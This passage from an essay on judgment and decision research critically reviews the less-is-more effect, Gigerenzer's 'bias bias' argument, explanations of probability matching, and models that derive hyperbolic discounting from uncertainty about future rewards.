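| Both | 1,225 | 60% | 735 |
| Neither | 1,225 | 50% | 612.5 |
| Total | 4,950 | 67.6% | 3,347.5 |

She scores about 68%, while the youngest scores 50% by guessing. The eldest can never use the recognition heuristic, so she scores only 60%. This is a *less-is-more effect*. It occurs whenever α is greater than β, provided both stay the same as a person learns more names. In this example, someone who recognizes 60 cities gets the best score, 68.1%.

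The eldest sister does worse because she has lost a good cue, not because she uses too much information. If she remembered which 50 names she knew before she started studying, she could apply the 80% rule to the same 2,500 pairs. If she also got 60% of the other pairs right, she would score about 70% overall and beat her sister.

The example also assumes that studying has not raised the eldest sister's β, her accuracy at comparing cities she recognizes. If β rose from 60% to 70% by the time she knew every city, she would do better than the middle sister. Pachur, in *Recognition-based inference*, examined ten data sets on subjects such as city populations, hockey players and company profits. In nine of them, people who recognized more objects also tended to be better at comparing the ones they recognized. When Pachur included the observed correlations in simulations, the less-is-more effect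 became rarer and smaller in all ten data sets, though in some only slightly.

Direct tests have given mixed results. In one, Germans learned to recognize the names of more American cities over four weeks, and their judgments of which cities were larger became significantly less accurate. But when people forecast matches in the 2004 European soccer championship, those who had heard of all or almost all the teams did best. The effect is hard to detect because it is often small. Pachur calculates that with α at 80% and β at 70%, full recognition lowers accuracy by only 2.6 percentage points compared with the best level of partial recognition.

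### Giving information less weight

Parpart and her coauthors accept that simple rules can beat ordinary regression, but deny that ignoring information is ever best. They describe both methods by their *prior*, meaning what a learner assumes before seeing any data. Ordinary regression in effect has no prior, so a small sample can give it almost any weights. A heuristic has a prior so strong that no amount of data can override it.

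One derivation of tallying starts with a person who knows which way each cue points but not how strongly. The prior for each weight is half of a bell curve, which allows only weights with the correct sign. Its width depends on η, and a small η means a strong belief that the weights are close to zero. As η shrinks, the data matter less, and the average estimate of every weight approaches the same value, about 0.8 × η. Since only the weights' relative sizes affect which of two options comes out ahead, equal weights make the model count cues, which is tallying. A second model has a prior that suppresses the correlations between cues. With the right decision rule, it turns into take-the-best as the prior grows stronger.

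Parpart and colleagues then varied the strength of the priors on the same 20 data sets. A prior of intermediate strength predicted better than either extreme in every data set. The earlier example with five cues illustrates why. With 40 past cases, regression has an error of 9.0 and equal weights have an error of 8.4, but a mixture of 29% regression weights and 71% equal weights has an error of about 8.3. With 400 cases, the best mixture is 80% regression, and it still has a lower error than either method alone.

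This refutes the strong claim that discarding information can be better than any way of using it, but not the weaker claim that a heuristic can beat a particular method that uses more information. Gigerenzer and Brighton themselves cite ridge regression, which shrinks weights toward zero, as a method that gains accuracy by accepting some bias. The simulations show that some intermediate strength would have predicted best, but they don't solve the practical problem of choosing that strength before knowing the answers. A poor choice can lose more accuracy than it gains.

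A later paper, *Robust priors for regularized regression* (2020), uses tallying and take-the-best as starting assumptions within a larger regression model. The model stays close to the heuristic when data are scarce and moves away from it as data accumulate. The paper compares this to how experts develop more complex knowledge with experience.

### Whether people use these rules

Simulating a rule can't show that people follow it. Goldstein and Gigerenzer asked 22 University of Chicago students to choose the larger city in pairs of German cities. When the students recognized only one city, they chose it 90% of the time on average. Oppenheimer (2003) objects that most people who recognize Berlin also know that it is one of Germany's largest cities, so almost any theory predicts that they will choose it. The 90% figure is also weaker evidence than it seems, because someone who knew every population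 and ignored recognition would still choose the recognized city about 80% of the time. This estimate comes from a related survey of Chicago students, in which recognition validity for German cities was about 80%.

Defenders reply that people use the rule selectively, where recognition is a good guide, and switch to other rules elsewhere. Gigerenzer and Brighton say that on unfamiliar problems, a substantial proportion of people keep looking until two cues favor the same option. Allowing for several rules makes the theory more realistic but harder to test. A person who departs from take-the-best may be following another rule, and researchers can't check this unless the theory specifies in advance which rule applies. Gigerenzer and Brighton acknowledge that nobody fully understands how the mind selects a heuristic.

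People may use a successful rule for reasons other than its success. Markowitz could have split his savings equally to avoid the trouble of calculating, and the rule would still have done well in the later tests. Parpart and colleagues also suggest that people may give information less weight instead of ignoring it, and that a heuristic may match their choices only because it approximates this more sophisticated strategy. Gigerenzer and Brighton can answer that ecological rationality concerns how well a rule works, and that a stag who judges a rival by the loudness of his roar needs no theory of statistics. That is a good defense of the rule, but predicting what people will do when conditions change also requires knowing why they use it.

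### The "bias bias"

Gigerenzer (2018), in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, argues more broadly that behavioral economists have a *bias bias*, a tendency to see systematic errors where there is only random error or no demonstrable error at all. He thinks they expect small samples to behave like very large ones, mistake random errors for systematic ones, and assume that two logically equivalent descriptions convey the same information. He also suggests motives for finding bias. Behavioral economics is defined by people's departures from rational choice and so depends on finding them, and Exxon funded research on jurors' failings after a jury awarded $5.3 billion over an oil spill in Alaska. Such motives are a reason to check the findings, but they don't make any particular finding wrong.

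One of his examples of random error concerns the risk of death. In 1978, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked 39 students how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. On average, the students overestimated deaths from rare causes, such as botulism, and underestimated deaths from common ones. Members of the same team later attributed these errors to the availability heuristic, since talk of a rare danger can make it easier to remember and imagine. The study became a standard argument that the public is unfit to judge the risks of technology.

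Gigerenzer attributes the pattern to regression to the mean. He relies on a 2005 replication of the study, in which Ralph Hertwig and colleagues found nearly the same curve when they predicted people's estimates from the true figures. When they predicted the true figures from the estimates, people seemed to underestimate rare risks instead. Causes that people thought killed 10 to 100 Americans a year actually killed about 50 to 500. Gigerenzer concludes that neither bias exists and that both curves come from random error.

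Gigerenzer's conclusion goes too far. Suppose a disease kills 100 people a year, and half the students answer 1,000 while half answer 10. The geometric mean, which Lichtenstein and colleagues plotted, is exactly 100. Random errors of this kind cancel out for both rare and common causes, so they can't produce the original curve. They can produce the reversed one, because the causes with very low estimates will include many that happened to be underestimated. The original curve therefore reflects a real pattern in people's average answers, which are too close together. This is a bias by Gigerenzer's own definition, a systematic gap between average judgments and true values.

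It is less clear whether this is a mistake. A student who has only a vague idea of how many people die of botulism can reduce her expected error by moving her answer toward the figure for a typical cause of death. Like someone who uses equal weights, she accepts some bias in return for less variance. Random memory errors, as in Costello and Watts's model, can also pull average answers toward the middle. The curve is therefore poor evidence for availability, as Gigerenzer argues, but it does contain systematic error, which he denies.

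Gigerenzer's objection that names such as "availability" and "representativeness" explain too much is stronger. Researchers have used representativeness to explain both the gambler's fallacy, in which people expect a streak to end, and belief in the hot hand, in which they expect it to continue. If representativeness fits both expectations equally well, it can't predict which one people will have. Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that representativeness doesn't need to be defined in advance because researchers can measure it by asking people.

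Gigerenzer also denies that biases are as incurable as optical illusions. Only 21% of 160 gynecologists could work out the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram had breast cancer when they received the information as conditional probabilities. After they learned to restate the problem as counts of women, 87% could. In another study, a two-hour course raised college students' success on such problems from 10% to 90%, and the improvement lasted at least three months. These results are strong evidence that people can learn to avoid such errors, though they also confirm that most of the doctors made the error before training.

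Gigerenzer, who is a party to the debate, extends the argument in his 2024 account to nudges, which are small changes in how governments present choices, meant to counteract people's biases. An analysis of 212 studies found that nudges had a small to medium effect on average, but other researchers found no evidence of a benefit after correcting for journals' tendency to publish successful studies. Such weak results don't prove that the biases are imaginary, but they weaken the case for nudging, which governments adopted largely because they thought those biases were harmful and hard to correct.

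## Probability matching as error, pattern search or response to competition

In a simple prediction game, a player earns a few cents for each correct guess about whether a green or a red light will come on. Green has a 70% chance each time, regardless of which lights came before. The best strategy is to predict green every time, which psychologists call *maximizing*. Since the early 1950s, experimenters have found that many people instead predict green about 70% of the time and red about 30%. Choosing each option as often as it pays off is called *probability matching*.

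### The cost of matching

If green has probability p and a player predicts it in a share f of the rounds, without any clue to what is coming, the expected share of correct predictions is:

f × p + (1 − f) × (1 − p)

A matcher predicts the more likely outcome as often as it occurs, so if its probability is p, the matcher is right with probability p² + (1 − p)². When p is 70%, a matcher is right 58% of the time and a maximizer 70%. The gap equals (1 − p)(2p − 1) and never exceeds 12.5 percentage points, so the stakes in most experiments are small. In *The Effects of Heuristics and Apophenia on Probabilistic Choice*, Ellerby and Tunney (2017) paid 2 pence for each correct prediction over 420 rounds, so a maximizer could expect £5.88 and a matcher £4.87.

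The mistake is small but unusually clear. The research review *Probability Matching, Fast and Slow* (Koehler and James, 2014) explains that every prediction of red exchanges a 70% chance of a payment for a 30% chance of the same payment. No attitude to risk can justify this, since anyone who wants the payment should prefer the better chance of getting it. Defenders of matching therefore have to question the assumptions about the task. Players may not believe that the lights are random, may be used to competing for prizes, or may want something besides money. *To maximize or randomize?* (Lo, Marlowe and Zhang, 2021) mentions earlier suggestions that players vary their predictions to avoid boredom or to get more satisfaction from predicting the rarer outcome.

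### Searching for a pattern

Experimenters often don't tell players how the computer chooses the lights, so a player may reasonably suspect a pattern. Someone who has worked out a repeating sequence of eight greens and four reds will predict every light correctly by choosing green two thirds of the time, in the right places.

Searching for a pattern can be worthwhile even if a pattern is unlikely. Suppose a game has 288 rounds, green comes on two thirds of the time, and a player spends the first 96 rounds looking for a pattern. If she matches while she looks, she gets about 11 fewer predictions right than a maximizer would. If she then finds a pattern that lets her predict every remaining round, she gets 64 more right than a maximizer would over those 192 rounds. On average, the search increases her number of correct predictions if her chance of finding such a pattern is above one in six.

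*The smart potential behind probability matching* (Gaissmaier and Schooler, 2008) tested whether matchers have this advantage. Players first predicted a random sequence and then one with a pattern. Some of those who had matched in the random part were more likely to find the pattern. Other matchers had used a cruder strategy, win-stay, lose-shift, repeating a prediction after a success and changing it after a failure. In a game with two lights, this means predicting whichever light came on last. If green comes on 70% of the time, a player who does this will predict green 70% of the time without estimating how common it is. In one of the two experiments, the players who used this shortcut had low working memory capacity.

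Wolford and colleagues made the outcomes alternate more often, which makes a sequence look more random although it is less so, and players maximized more. They also found that players matched less when doing a second task at the same time, as one would expect if matching comes from an effortful search for patterns. Otto, Taylor and Markman later found that a second task did not reduce matching.

Koehler and James doubt that searching explains matching. The player sees which light comes on whatever she predicted, so she could predict green every time while watching for a pattern. In the 288-round example, she would then avoid losing about 11 correct predictions. Koehler and James suggest that matching might even cause the search. A player who has decided to predict seven greens and three reds must choose where to put the reds, and may start looking for a pattern to help her.

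Koehler and James had already tested the pattern explanation in *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* (2009). They told 120 students that they would draw 20 marbles at random from a bag, putting each one back before the next draw, and pay 50 cents for each correct guess of a marble's color. Some students first watched 40 draws one by one, while others learned only the totals, 30 green and 10 red. Some then guessed one marble at a time, while others stated how many times they would guess each color. Students who received and gave only totals could neither notice a pattern nor exploit one, but they matched about as much as the others. Of the 102 students included in the analysis, 46 matched exactly and 14 maximized.

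In a second version with hypothetical payments, exact matching was most common among students who were given only totals and answered only with totals. This may be partly because a proportion is easier to match exactly when stating a total. Even so, the two experiments rule out pattern search as a general explanation of matching.

### Sharing a prize

Probability matching can make sense when players compete. Suppose green comes up 70% of the time and red 30%, and those of ten players who predict correctly split $10. If all ten predict green, each can expect 70 cents, but a single player who switches to red can expect $3. If seven predict green and three predict red, everyone can expect $1. A player who then switched from green to red could expect only 75 cents, and one who switched from red to green about 88 cents, so nobody has a reason to change.

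Ecologists call this kind of balance the ideal free distribution. Ellerby and Tunney list studies in which ducks, cranes, deer, fish and other animals spread themselves among feeding places in proportion to the food available.

The stable split depends on the number of players. With only two, both should predict green, since each then wins $3.50 on average but would average only $3 by switching to red. A group can also produce the split without any individual matching, for example if seven people always predict green and three always predict red.

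People can learn to match when competition makes it worthwhile. In *Of matchers and maximizers*, Schulze, van Ravenzwaaij and Newell (2015) rewarded matching in some competitive games and maximizing in others, and players eventually adopted whichever strategy was rewarded. Models in which players learn to avoid their competitors described these choices best. In the ordinary light game, one player's correct prediction doesn't reduce anyone else's reward, so someone who matches there out of a habit of avoiding competitors is misapplying a strategy that can work in competition.

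Solitary animals can also have a reason to divide their time, because food may build up in one place while they feed in another. Psychologists call the resulting pattern the matching law, and the similar name has led to some confusion with probability matching. Ellerby and Tunney point out that when each attempt has a fixed chance of success, as in the light game, the matching law predicts maximizing, and that pigeons come close to maximizing.

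### When a whole population faces the same risk

Brennan and Lo, whose model Lo and colleagues describe, offer an evolutionary explanation. Imagine animals that each choose action a or b once, reproduce and die. In 70% of generations, a produces three offspring and b produces none. In the other 30%, the results are reversed. Offspring inherit their parents' probability f of choosing a. A large population therefore multiplies by 3f in some generations and by 3(1 − f) in the others, and its long-run growth per generation is:

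(3f)^0.7 × (3(1 − f))^0.3

The population's long-run growth rate is highest when f is 70%, at which point the population multiplies by about 1.63 per generation. Animals that always choose a average more offspring, 2.1 each compared with 1.74 for matchers, but they all die out the first time b is the right choice. Their chance of lasting ten generations is 3%.

Matching wins in this model because every animal that chooses the same action has the same luck. If each animal's luck were independent, animals that always chose action a would take over. In the light game, one player's bad luck doesn't affect the others, so the risks are independent. Lo and colleagues therefore suggest that people apply preferences that evolved under shared risks to a setting where those preferences don't fit.

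In a test of the model, 82 volunteers recruited at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology predicted 200 times whether a picture of Angelina Jolie or Brad Pitt would appear. One of the pictures came up 70% of the time. Some players earned two virtual dollars for a correct prediction and nothing for a wrong one. If virtual dollars were offspring, evolution would favor matching under this scheme. Other players earned two for a correct prediction and one for a wrong one. A population that always chose the more common picture would then survive generations in which that choice was wrong, so evolution would favor maximizing. Under expected utility theory, maximizing is the better strategy in both payment schemes.

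Lo and colleagues excluded seven inattentive players and the first 50 rounds. As the model predicted, the remaining players chose the common picture less often when wrong predictions earned nothing (p = .022, one-sided). Ordinary incentives don't explain this, because players gained more from being right in that condition, and larger rewards for accuracy usually reduce matching.

The test still only weakly supports an evolutionary explanation. The sample was small, and neither group behaved exactly as the model predicted. 44% of the players thought they had found a pattern, and these players varied their predictions more. Earning nothing for a wrong answer may simply have made people try harder to predict every picture. Even if Brennan and Lo are right about where the tendency came from, a player who follows it in the laboratory earns less than a maximizer.

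### The answer that comes to mind first

Koehler and James think most probability matching comes from answering the wrong question. A person who hears that a die has seven green faces and three red ones immediately expects about seven greens in ten rolls. That expectation is sound, but the person also uses it to decide how many times to predict green, when the best strategy is to predict green all ten times.

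*Banking on a Bad Bet* tested this idea by changing how easily an expected total would come to mind. Some participants predicted ten rounds of a single game, such as rolling a die or spinning a wheel, while others predicted one round of each of ten games. The more likely outcome always had a 70% chance. Exact matching fell from 38% of participants with the repeated game to 3% with the varied games, and maximizing rose from 44% to 70%. Pattern search could also explain this result, since people have little reason to expect a pattern across ten unrelated games. It is harder for pattern search to explain another of the experiments, in which everyone predicted the same ten rolls of a die. Participants who first stated how many times each color would come up matched more often than those who first stated which color was more likely on a single roll.

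Many matchers recognize that maximizing is better when they see both strategies described. In a 2010 study, Koehler and James hid a dollar coin under one cup in each of ten pairs, using a ten-sided die to choose between the green cup and the red one. Before turning over the cups, they described one player who had chosen green every time and another who had chosen seven greens and three reds. Over 40% of the participants who had matched said that the first player should expect to earn more. When other participants compared the two strategies before playing, more of them maximized. In the marble experiment, however, only 18 of the 46 exact matchers ranked maximizing above matching, so failing to think of maximizing can't fully explain matching.

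In *Is probability matching smart?* (2003), West and Stanovich studied 1,557 university students in three experiments and found that most did not maximize. Those who did tended to report higher scores on the SAT, an American college admission test. Koehler and James also found more maximizing among people who did well on three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. These results make it less likely that matching usually results from careful thought, though they don't by themselves establish which choice is right.

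West and Stanovich also found that matchers were more likely to commit the gambler's fallacy. Someone who thinks red is due after a run of greens has a reason to predict red. She misunderstands how random sequences behave, and teaching her to compare the average payoffs of two strategies might not correct that.

### Feedback and practice

Players improve with practice, but slowly. Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy (2002), in *A re‐examination of probability matching and rational choice*, told players after every 50 rounds how many predictions they had gotten right and how many they could have gotten right with the best strategy. In a game of 300 rounds, 6 of 16 players predicted the more common outcome at least 50 times in a row, compared with 8 of 12 in a game of 1,800 rounds. Pattern search is a weaker justification for matching after hundreds of rounds, because a simple pattern becomes less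 likely with each round in which players fail to find one.

Ellerby and Tunney tried to separate the effects of intuition and belief in patterns. They told some of their 120 players that the two outcomes had probabilities of 70% and 30%, and some that the sequence had no pattern. Players who were told the probabilities maximized more, even in the last third of the game, when the others had had plenty of time to learn the probabilities themselves. Telling players that there was no pattern made no significant difference to their choices. In a second experiment with 60 players, hiding the results until the end of every ten rounds also had no effect, but players who said they had relied on strategy instead of intuition maximized more.

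This is good evidence for the role of intuition but only weak evidence against pattern search. Neither the warning nor the hidden results changed how strongly players said they believed in a pattern, so the experiments couldn't test the effect of changing that belief. Players also rated their belief only after 420 rounds, when some may have already stopped looking for a pattern.

A statistical model of another experiment suggests that pattern search is common but explains only a small part of the lost accuracy. In that experiment, 84 young adults predicted 300 times whether a ball would appear on the left or the right, and one side had a 70% chance. In the last 100 rounds, they chose the more common side 77% of the time. The model implies that about 85% of them looked for patterns, nearly always simple ones that depended on the last one or two outcomes. It predicts that they would have chosen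 the common side in these rounds:

| What players do in the model | Choices of the more common side |
|---|---|
| Behave as estimated | 76% |
| Stop searching for patterns | 82% |
| Stop giving extra weight to recent outcomes | 89% |
| Stop exploring | 94% |

Exploration has the largest effect, but the term covers any choice that the rest of the model can't explain. A player who predicts the rarer side to test a new hunch about the sequence would count as exploring. The model therefore shows that simple, learned patterns are not the main reason people fail to maximize, but it can't exclude a broader search for patterns.

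### Baboons and a third option

Baboons can maximize, which suggests that maximizing doesn't require careful thought. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* (Saldana, Claidière and colleagues, 2022) compares people and Guinea baboons on similar games. With two shapes that gave a reward 70% and 30% of the time, people chose the better shape at the matching rate or somewhat more often. With three shapes that gave a reward 70%, 15% and 15% of the time, they came closer to maximizing. The baboons maximized in both games when a wrong choice earned nothing. When they could correct a wrong choice and still get food, they often chose at random or kept choosing the same position on the screen.

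Saldana and colleagues conclude that people search for patterns when the search is easy and give up when a third option makes it harder. The results fit that explanation, but they also fit learning from rewards. Matching in the three-shape game gives only 53.5% correct answers, which is 16.5 percentage points below maximizing, compared with 12 points below in the two-shape game. The best shape also stands out more, because each alternative is correct only 15% of the time. Koehler and James suggest that rewards can teach an animal or a person to maximize without understanding why it works. The baboons' success is therefore compatible with Koehler and James's view that people need to think before they maximize in a game they have only heard described.

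### What groups find and miss

Schulze, Gaissmaier and Newell, in *Maximizing as satisficing*, compared 81 individuals with 27 groups of three. Everyone predicted whether a square would appear above or below a cross. The outcomes were random for half the game and followed a repeating 12-step pattern for the other half. Some players had the random half first and others second. In both halves, the square appeared in one position two thirds of the time.

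In the random half, groups maximized as much as the best of three individuals. In the pattern half, they had no clear advantage over the average individual. By the end of that half, 14 groups had found the pattern, but seven were still trying to maximize, so they got about 67% of answers correct when they could have got 100%. Five of these seven had played the random half first. Some groups had decided that any pattern would be too complicated to find and that maximizing was good enough.

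The study also weakens the claim that matchers are especially good at finding patterns. When Schulze and colleagues divided players by how closely they had matched in the random half, the closer matchers were not significantly better at finding the pattern (p = .137). Success was more common among players who had chosen the more likely position between 70% and 90% of the time. Some variety in a player's predictions may indicate useful searching, but exact matching showed no advantage.

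In their conversations, all 27 groups looked for patterns in the sequence, and 24 explicitly suggested maximizing. Only one explicitly suggested matching its predictions to the frequencies. For most groups, then, any matching was probably a by-product of trying to predict each outcome. In the games with cups and marbles, by contrast, people knew the odds in advance, and many chose the matching proportions exactly.

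### Which matchers have a good reason

Looking for a pattern can justify some probability matching when people don't know how the outcomes arise and have seen too few to rule a pattern out. The justification is only partial, because they could usually look for one while predicting the more common outcome. It is stronger when trying out a prediction helps them test an idea or remember the sequence. It doesn't apply to people who use win-stay, lose-shift or who have been told that the draws are independent.

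Competition justifies a mixture of choices when enough people share the reward, but the best mixture depends on the number of rivals and how they divide the prize. The evolutionary model could explain why people tend to match, but it doesn't make matching a good way to earn money from independent bets. In games with known odds, random draws and no rivals, matching is still an error, and many matchers agree once someone describes the alternative.

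## Hyperbolic discounting under uncertainty about the future

A player in the light game may suspect a pattern where the experimenter knows there is none. Similarly, someone choosing between a small reward soon and a larger one later may doubt that the larger one will ever arrive. People making such choices are often very impatient about a delay that starts now but much less impatient about an equal delay that starts later. Many psychologists and economists see this difference as a sign of poor self-control.

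A *discount function*, D(t), is the share of a reward's value that remains when a person has to wait a time t for it. The two best-known functions are:

exponential discounting: D(t) = e^(−rt)

hyperbolic discounting: D(t) = 1/(1 + kt)

An exponential discounter reduces a reward's value by the same percentage for each day of waiting. A hyperbolic discounter's rate after a delay of t days is k/(1 + kt), which falls as the delay grows. If k is 0.2 per day, the rate is 20% a day at first, 10% a day after five days and about 7% a day after ten. People and other animals discount hyperbolically in many situations, according to *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*.

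Suppose a woman with k = 0.2 can have 10 now or 15 in four days. The 15 is worth 15/1.8, or 8.3, to her now, so she takes the 10. If the choice is between 10 on day 5 and 15 on day 9, the values are 10/2 = 5.0 and 15/2.8 = 5.4, so she prefers the 15. An exponential discounter would make the same choice both times, because four extra days always reduce the value of the larger reward by the same percentage.

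The accusation of irrationality concerns her choice on day 5. If her k is still 0.2, the 15 is again worth only 8.3, and she takes the 10. She has dropped her plan without learning anything relevant, which is called *dynamic inconsistency*. A trader could profit from her because she would pay a small fee on day 0 to exchange a claim to 10 on day 5 for a claim to 15 on day 9, and another fee on day 5 to change back.

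Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, repeat two examples from earlier economists of people changing their plans. In February, most people would rather do seven hours of unpleasant work, such as a tax return, on April 1 than eight hours on April 15, but as April 1 approaches they want to put it off. People also start saving for Christmas early in the year and then spend the money on a summer vacation.

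### One day or two

An experimenter can measure falling impatience in a single session by asking about rewards now and rewards later, but has to ask about the same two dated rewards on two different days to observe dynamic inconsistency. Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, noted that every experiment he knew of had taken place at a single point in time, and that researchers seemed to assume people would change their minds later.

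Ten years later, Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separated three properties of a person's choices:

- *Stationarity*: on any one day, the person's choice depends on the sizes of the two rewards and the gap between them, but not on how far away they both are.
- *Time invariance*: the person answers "10 now or 15 in four days?" the same way whatever the date.
- *Time consistency*: the person ranks 10 on day 5 and 15 on day 9 the same way on day 0 as on day 5.

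Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. The woman with k = 0.2 violates stationarity on day 0. If her answers are time invariant, she also violates time consistency, because she will take 10 on day 5 just as she did on day 0. Researchers who inferred dynamic inconsistency from a single session were therefore assuming time invariance, usually without mentioning it. That assumption is wrong for someone who learns something between the two days.

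### Rewards that may disappear

Waiting for a reward risks losing it. Dasgupta and Maskin describe a blackbird that waits near a raspberry bush for the fruit to ripen. A flock of crows may arrive at any time and eat it all. The *hazard rate*, λ, is the chance per unit of time that the crows arrive. If λ is constant and the bird knows it, the fruit survives to time t with probability e^(−λt), so the bird should discount exponentially.

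In 1998, Peter Sozou considered a hazard rate that is constant but unknown. Suppose half of all promises are safe, and the other half have a 50% chance of failing each week. A new promise has a 75% chance of surviving the first week and a 62.5% chance of surviving two. The risk is thus 25% in the first week but about 17% in the second. No individual promise becomes safer with time, but one that has lasted a week is more likely to be one of the safe ones.

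Sozou's model replaces the two kinds of promise with a whole range of hazard rates. Let the person's prior belief about λ be an exponential distribution with mean k, which has the density (1/k)e^(−λ/k). The chance that a reward survives to time t is the average of e^(−λt) over this distribution, a calculation that also appears in *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*:

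∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) ÷ (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

A person who cares only about the expected value of a reward, and doesn't mind waiting, will therefore discount hyperbolically. Other probability distributions over λ also produce falling impatience, though not exactly this curve.

This person will not switch on day 5, because a reward that has survived for a time T is evidence of a low hazard rate. By Bayes' rule, the new density is proportional to the old one multiplied by the chance of surviving that long:

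e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λT) = e^(−λ(1/k + T))

This distribution is also exponential, with mean 1/(1/k + T), or k/(1 + kT). After five days without a loss, a k of 0.2 has fallen to 0.1. A reward of 15 in four days is then worth 15/1.4, or about 10.7, so the person waits for it.

| Choice | Value of the 10 | Value of the 15 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| On day 0: 10 now or 15 on day 4 | 10 | 8.3 | 10 |
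| On day 0: 10 on day 5 or 15 on day 9 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 15 |
| On day 5, if k is still 0.2 | 10 | 8.3 | 10 |
| On day 5, if k has fallen to 0.1 | 10 | 10.7 | 15 |

Two people can thus give identical answers on day 0 even though only one of them will break the plan. The one who switches acts as if she had learned nothing from five uneventful days. If a stranger made her a new promise on day 5, she would be right to use 0.2 for it. An experimenter who retests her with new rewards from a new source therefore has not tested her consistency.

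Dasgupta and Maskin object that Sozou's model can't explain the tax and Christmas examples, and that it predicts the opposite, since people should become more determined to keep to the plan. They are right about the examples, but whether the model predicts the opposite depends on how rewards are lost. If a single event would destroy both rewards, the 15 is worth 7% more than the 10 on both days, and the person is just as determined as before. If each reward faces its own risk at the same unknown rate, the survival of both is stronger evidence that the rate is low. Then k falls to 0.067 and the 15 is worth 11.8 on day 5, so the person becomes more determined.

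Halevy (2005) proves more generally that someone who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule and discounts delay itself, apart from any risk, exponentially will keep to a plan whatever happens to the hazard rate. They show falling impatience if and only if the hazard rate falls. Death is an awkward example because the risk of dying rises after childhood. Halevy points out that as people survive, they may also learn that they are less frail than they feared, which could outweigh the effect of aging.

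*A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* explains that Sozou's account makes two assumptions, which researchers can check separately. The first is that people's estimates of the chance of getting a reward fall hyperbolically with the delay. The second is that people value the reward at its size multiplied by that chance, so a dislike of waiting plays no part. A person who completely trusts a promise of a reward but still won't wait for the reward contradicts the second assumption.

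### Rewards that may come early

Changing one's mind on day 5 isn't always a mistake either. In Dasgupta and Maskin's own model, the hazard rate is known but the reward may arrive ahead of time. Let V be the value of some fruit, T the day on which it will most likely ripen, q the chance per day that it ripens before then, and r the hazard rate for the crows. The fruit's expected value is:

V × [∫₀ᵀ q e^(−rt) dt + (1 − qT) e^(−rT)]

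Suppose raspberries worth 10 will probably ripen on day 5 and blackberries worth 13 on day 9. Let q be 5% a day for both and r 10% a day. At the start, the blackberries have an expected value of 6.8 and the raspberries 6.5, so a bird that can watch only one bush should watch the blackberries. If neither fruit has ripened by day 4 and the crows haven't come, the blackberries have an expected value of 8.6 and the raspberries 9.1, so the bird should switch to the raspberries.

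The blackberries were attractive partly because they might ripen early. Each day that nothing ripens, both fruits lose some of that chance, and the loss is greater for the more valuable one. The bird gains by changing its mind, and this is not dynamically inconsistent because the bird has learned that the fruit did not ripen early.

Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that animals and people evolved an urge to switch because arrival times were normally uncertain. This could explain where the urge comes from, but giving in to it still leaves someone worse off when the dates are fixed, as they are in most experiments and for most tax returns.

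### Forecasts that blur with distance

Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, derive the same hyperbolic curve for a person who cares as much about next year's pleasures as today's and has no fear of losing them, but can't imagine distant events clearly. They compare her to a driver who thinks a distant pothole is small and realizes too late that it is large. The driver misjudges the pothole's size, which doesn't imply indifference to future bumps.

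Suppose an event at time t will really be worth u. When the person imagines it, she gets an unbiased but noisy impression, s = u + ε. The noise has a variance of σ_ε² × t, so it grows in proportion to the delay. She also knows that events of this kind are worth μ on average, with a variance of σ_u². If both distributions are bell curves, Bayes' rule tells her to take a weighted average of her impression and μ:

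estimate = μ + D(t) × (s − μ)

The weight on the impression is the share of the total variance that comes from real differences between events:

D(t) = σ_u² ÷ (σ_u² + σ_ε² t) = 1/(1 + αt), where α = σ_ε²/σ_u²

If μ is zero, her average estimate is u/(1 + αt), which is the hyperbolic discount function with α in place of k. An economist who studied her choices without knowing about the noise would conclude that she discounts the future. The curve would be exponential only if the variance grew exponentially, which Gabaix and Laibson consider implausible.

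With α at 0.2, the numbers are the same as before, but this time most people switch from the larger reward to the smaller one. On day 0, a reward worth 10 on day 5 looks like 5.0 on average, and one worth 15 on day 9 looks like 5.4. On day 5, the person sees the 10 clearly, but the 15 is still four days away and looks like 8.3. In Sozou's model, the passing days supply evidence about both rewards, whereas here they make the earlier reward clear before the later one.

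An outsider who knows the true values can predict this change of mind, but the person can't, because her estimates on day 0 already use everything she knows. She doesn't want to bind herself to the plan, since she expects to be better informed on day 5. Someone who expected to have less self-control by then would want to. The outsider might still advise her to bind herself, because she doesn't mind waiting and 15 is more than 10, so the plan she drops was better on average.

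The model also predicts that some events will seem more valuable the further away they are. If events of a certain kind are worth 1 on average and α is 0.1, an event worth ½ seems to be worth ¾ from ten periods away. An ordinary dislike of waiting would never have this effect. Gabaix and Laibson also predict that people will be more patient when they are more intelligent, know the subject well or have more time to think. They cite an experiment by Alex Imas and colleagues in which people who had to wait an hour before dividing some work between two dates chose more patiently. In another study, monkeys behaved as if they discounted rewards by 10% per second in an abstract computer task, but showed very little discounting in a task that resembled foraging.

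These results support the view that measured impatience depends partly on understanding. They don't rule out a lack of self-control, since self-control might also improve with time to think. The model is more convincing for a trip or a new job, whose value a person has to imagine, than for a sum of money. Where it does apply, an algorithm that infers people's preferences by assuming hyperbolic discounting would wrongly treat uncertainty about the future as indifference to it.

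### The certainty of the present

Halevy emphasizes that only a reward available now is certain. People often pay more to remove the last bit of risk than to reduce a larger risk by the same proportion. Suppose promised money has a 2% chance of disappearing each week. Then $110 in four weeks has an expected value of $101.50, slightly more than $100 now. If both payments are delayed by half a year, the expected values are $60.00 for the $110 and $59.10 for the $100, so the later payment is ahead by the same percentage. Someone who places extra value on certainty may take the $100 when it is available now, but choose the $110 when both payments are distant and neither is certain.

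An experiment by Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma in 1995 fits the explanation that hyperbolic discounting reflects uncertainty about the future. When the payments were certain, 82% of participants preferred 100 Dutch guilders now to 110 in four weeks, but only 37% preferred 100 in 26 weeks to 110 in 30 weeks. When each payment had only a 50% chance of being made, the figures fell to 39% and 33%. Discounting alone can't produce this result, because halving the chance of both payments leaves their relative values unchanged.

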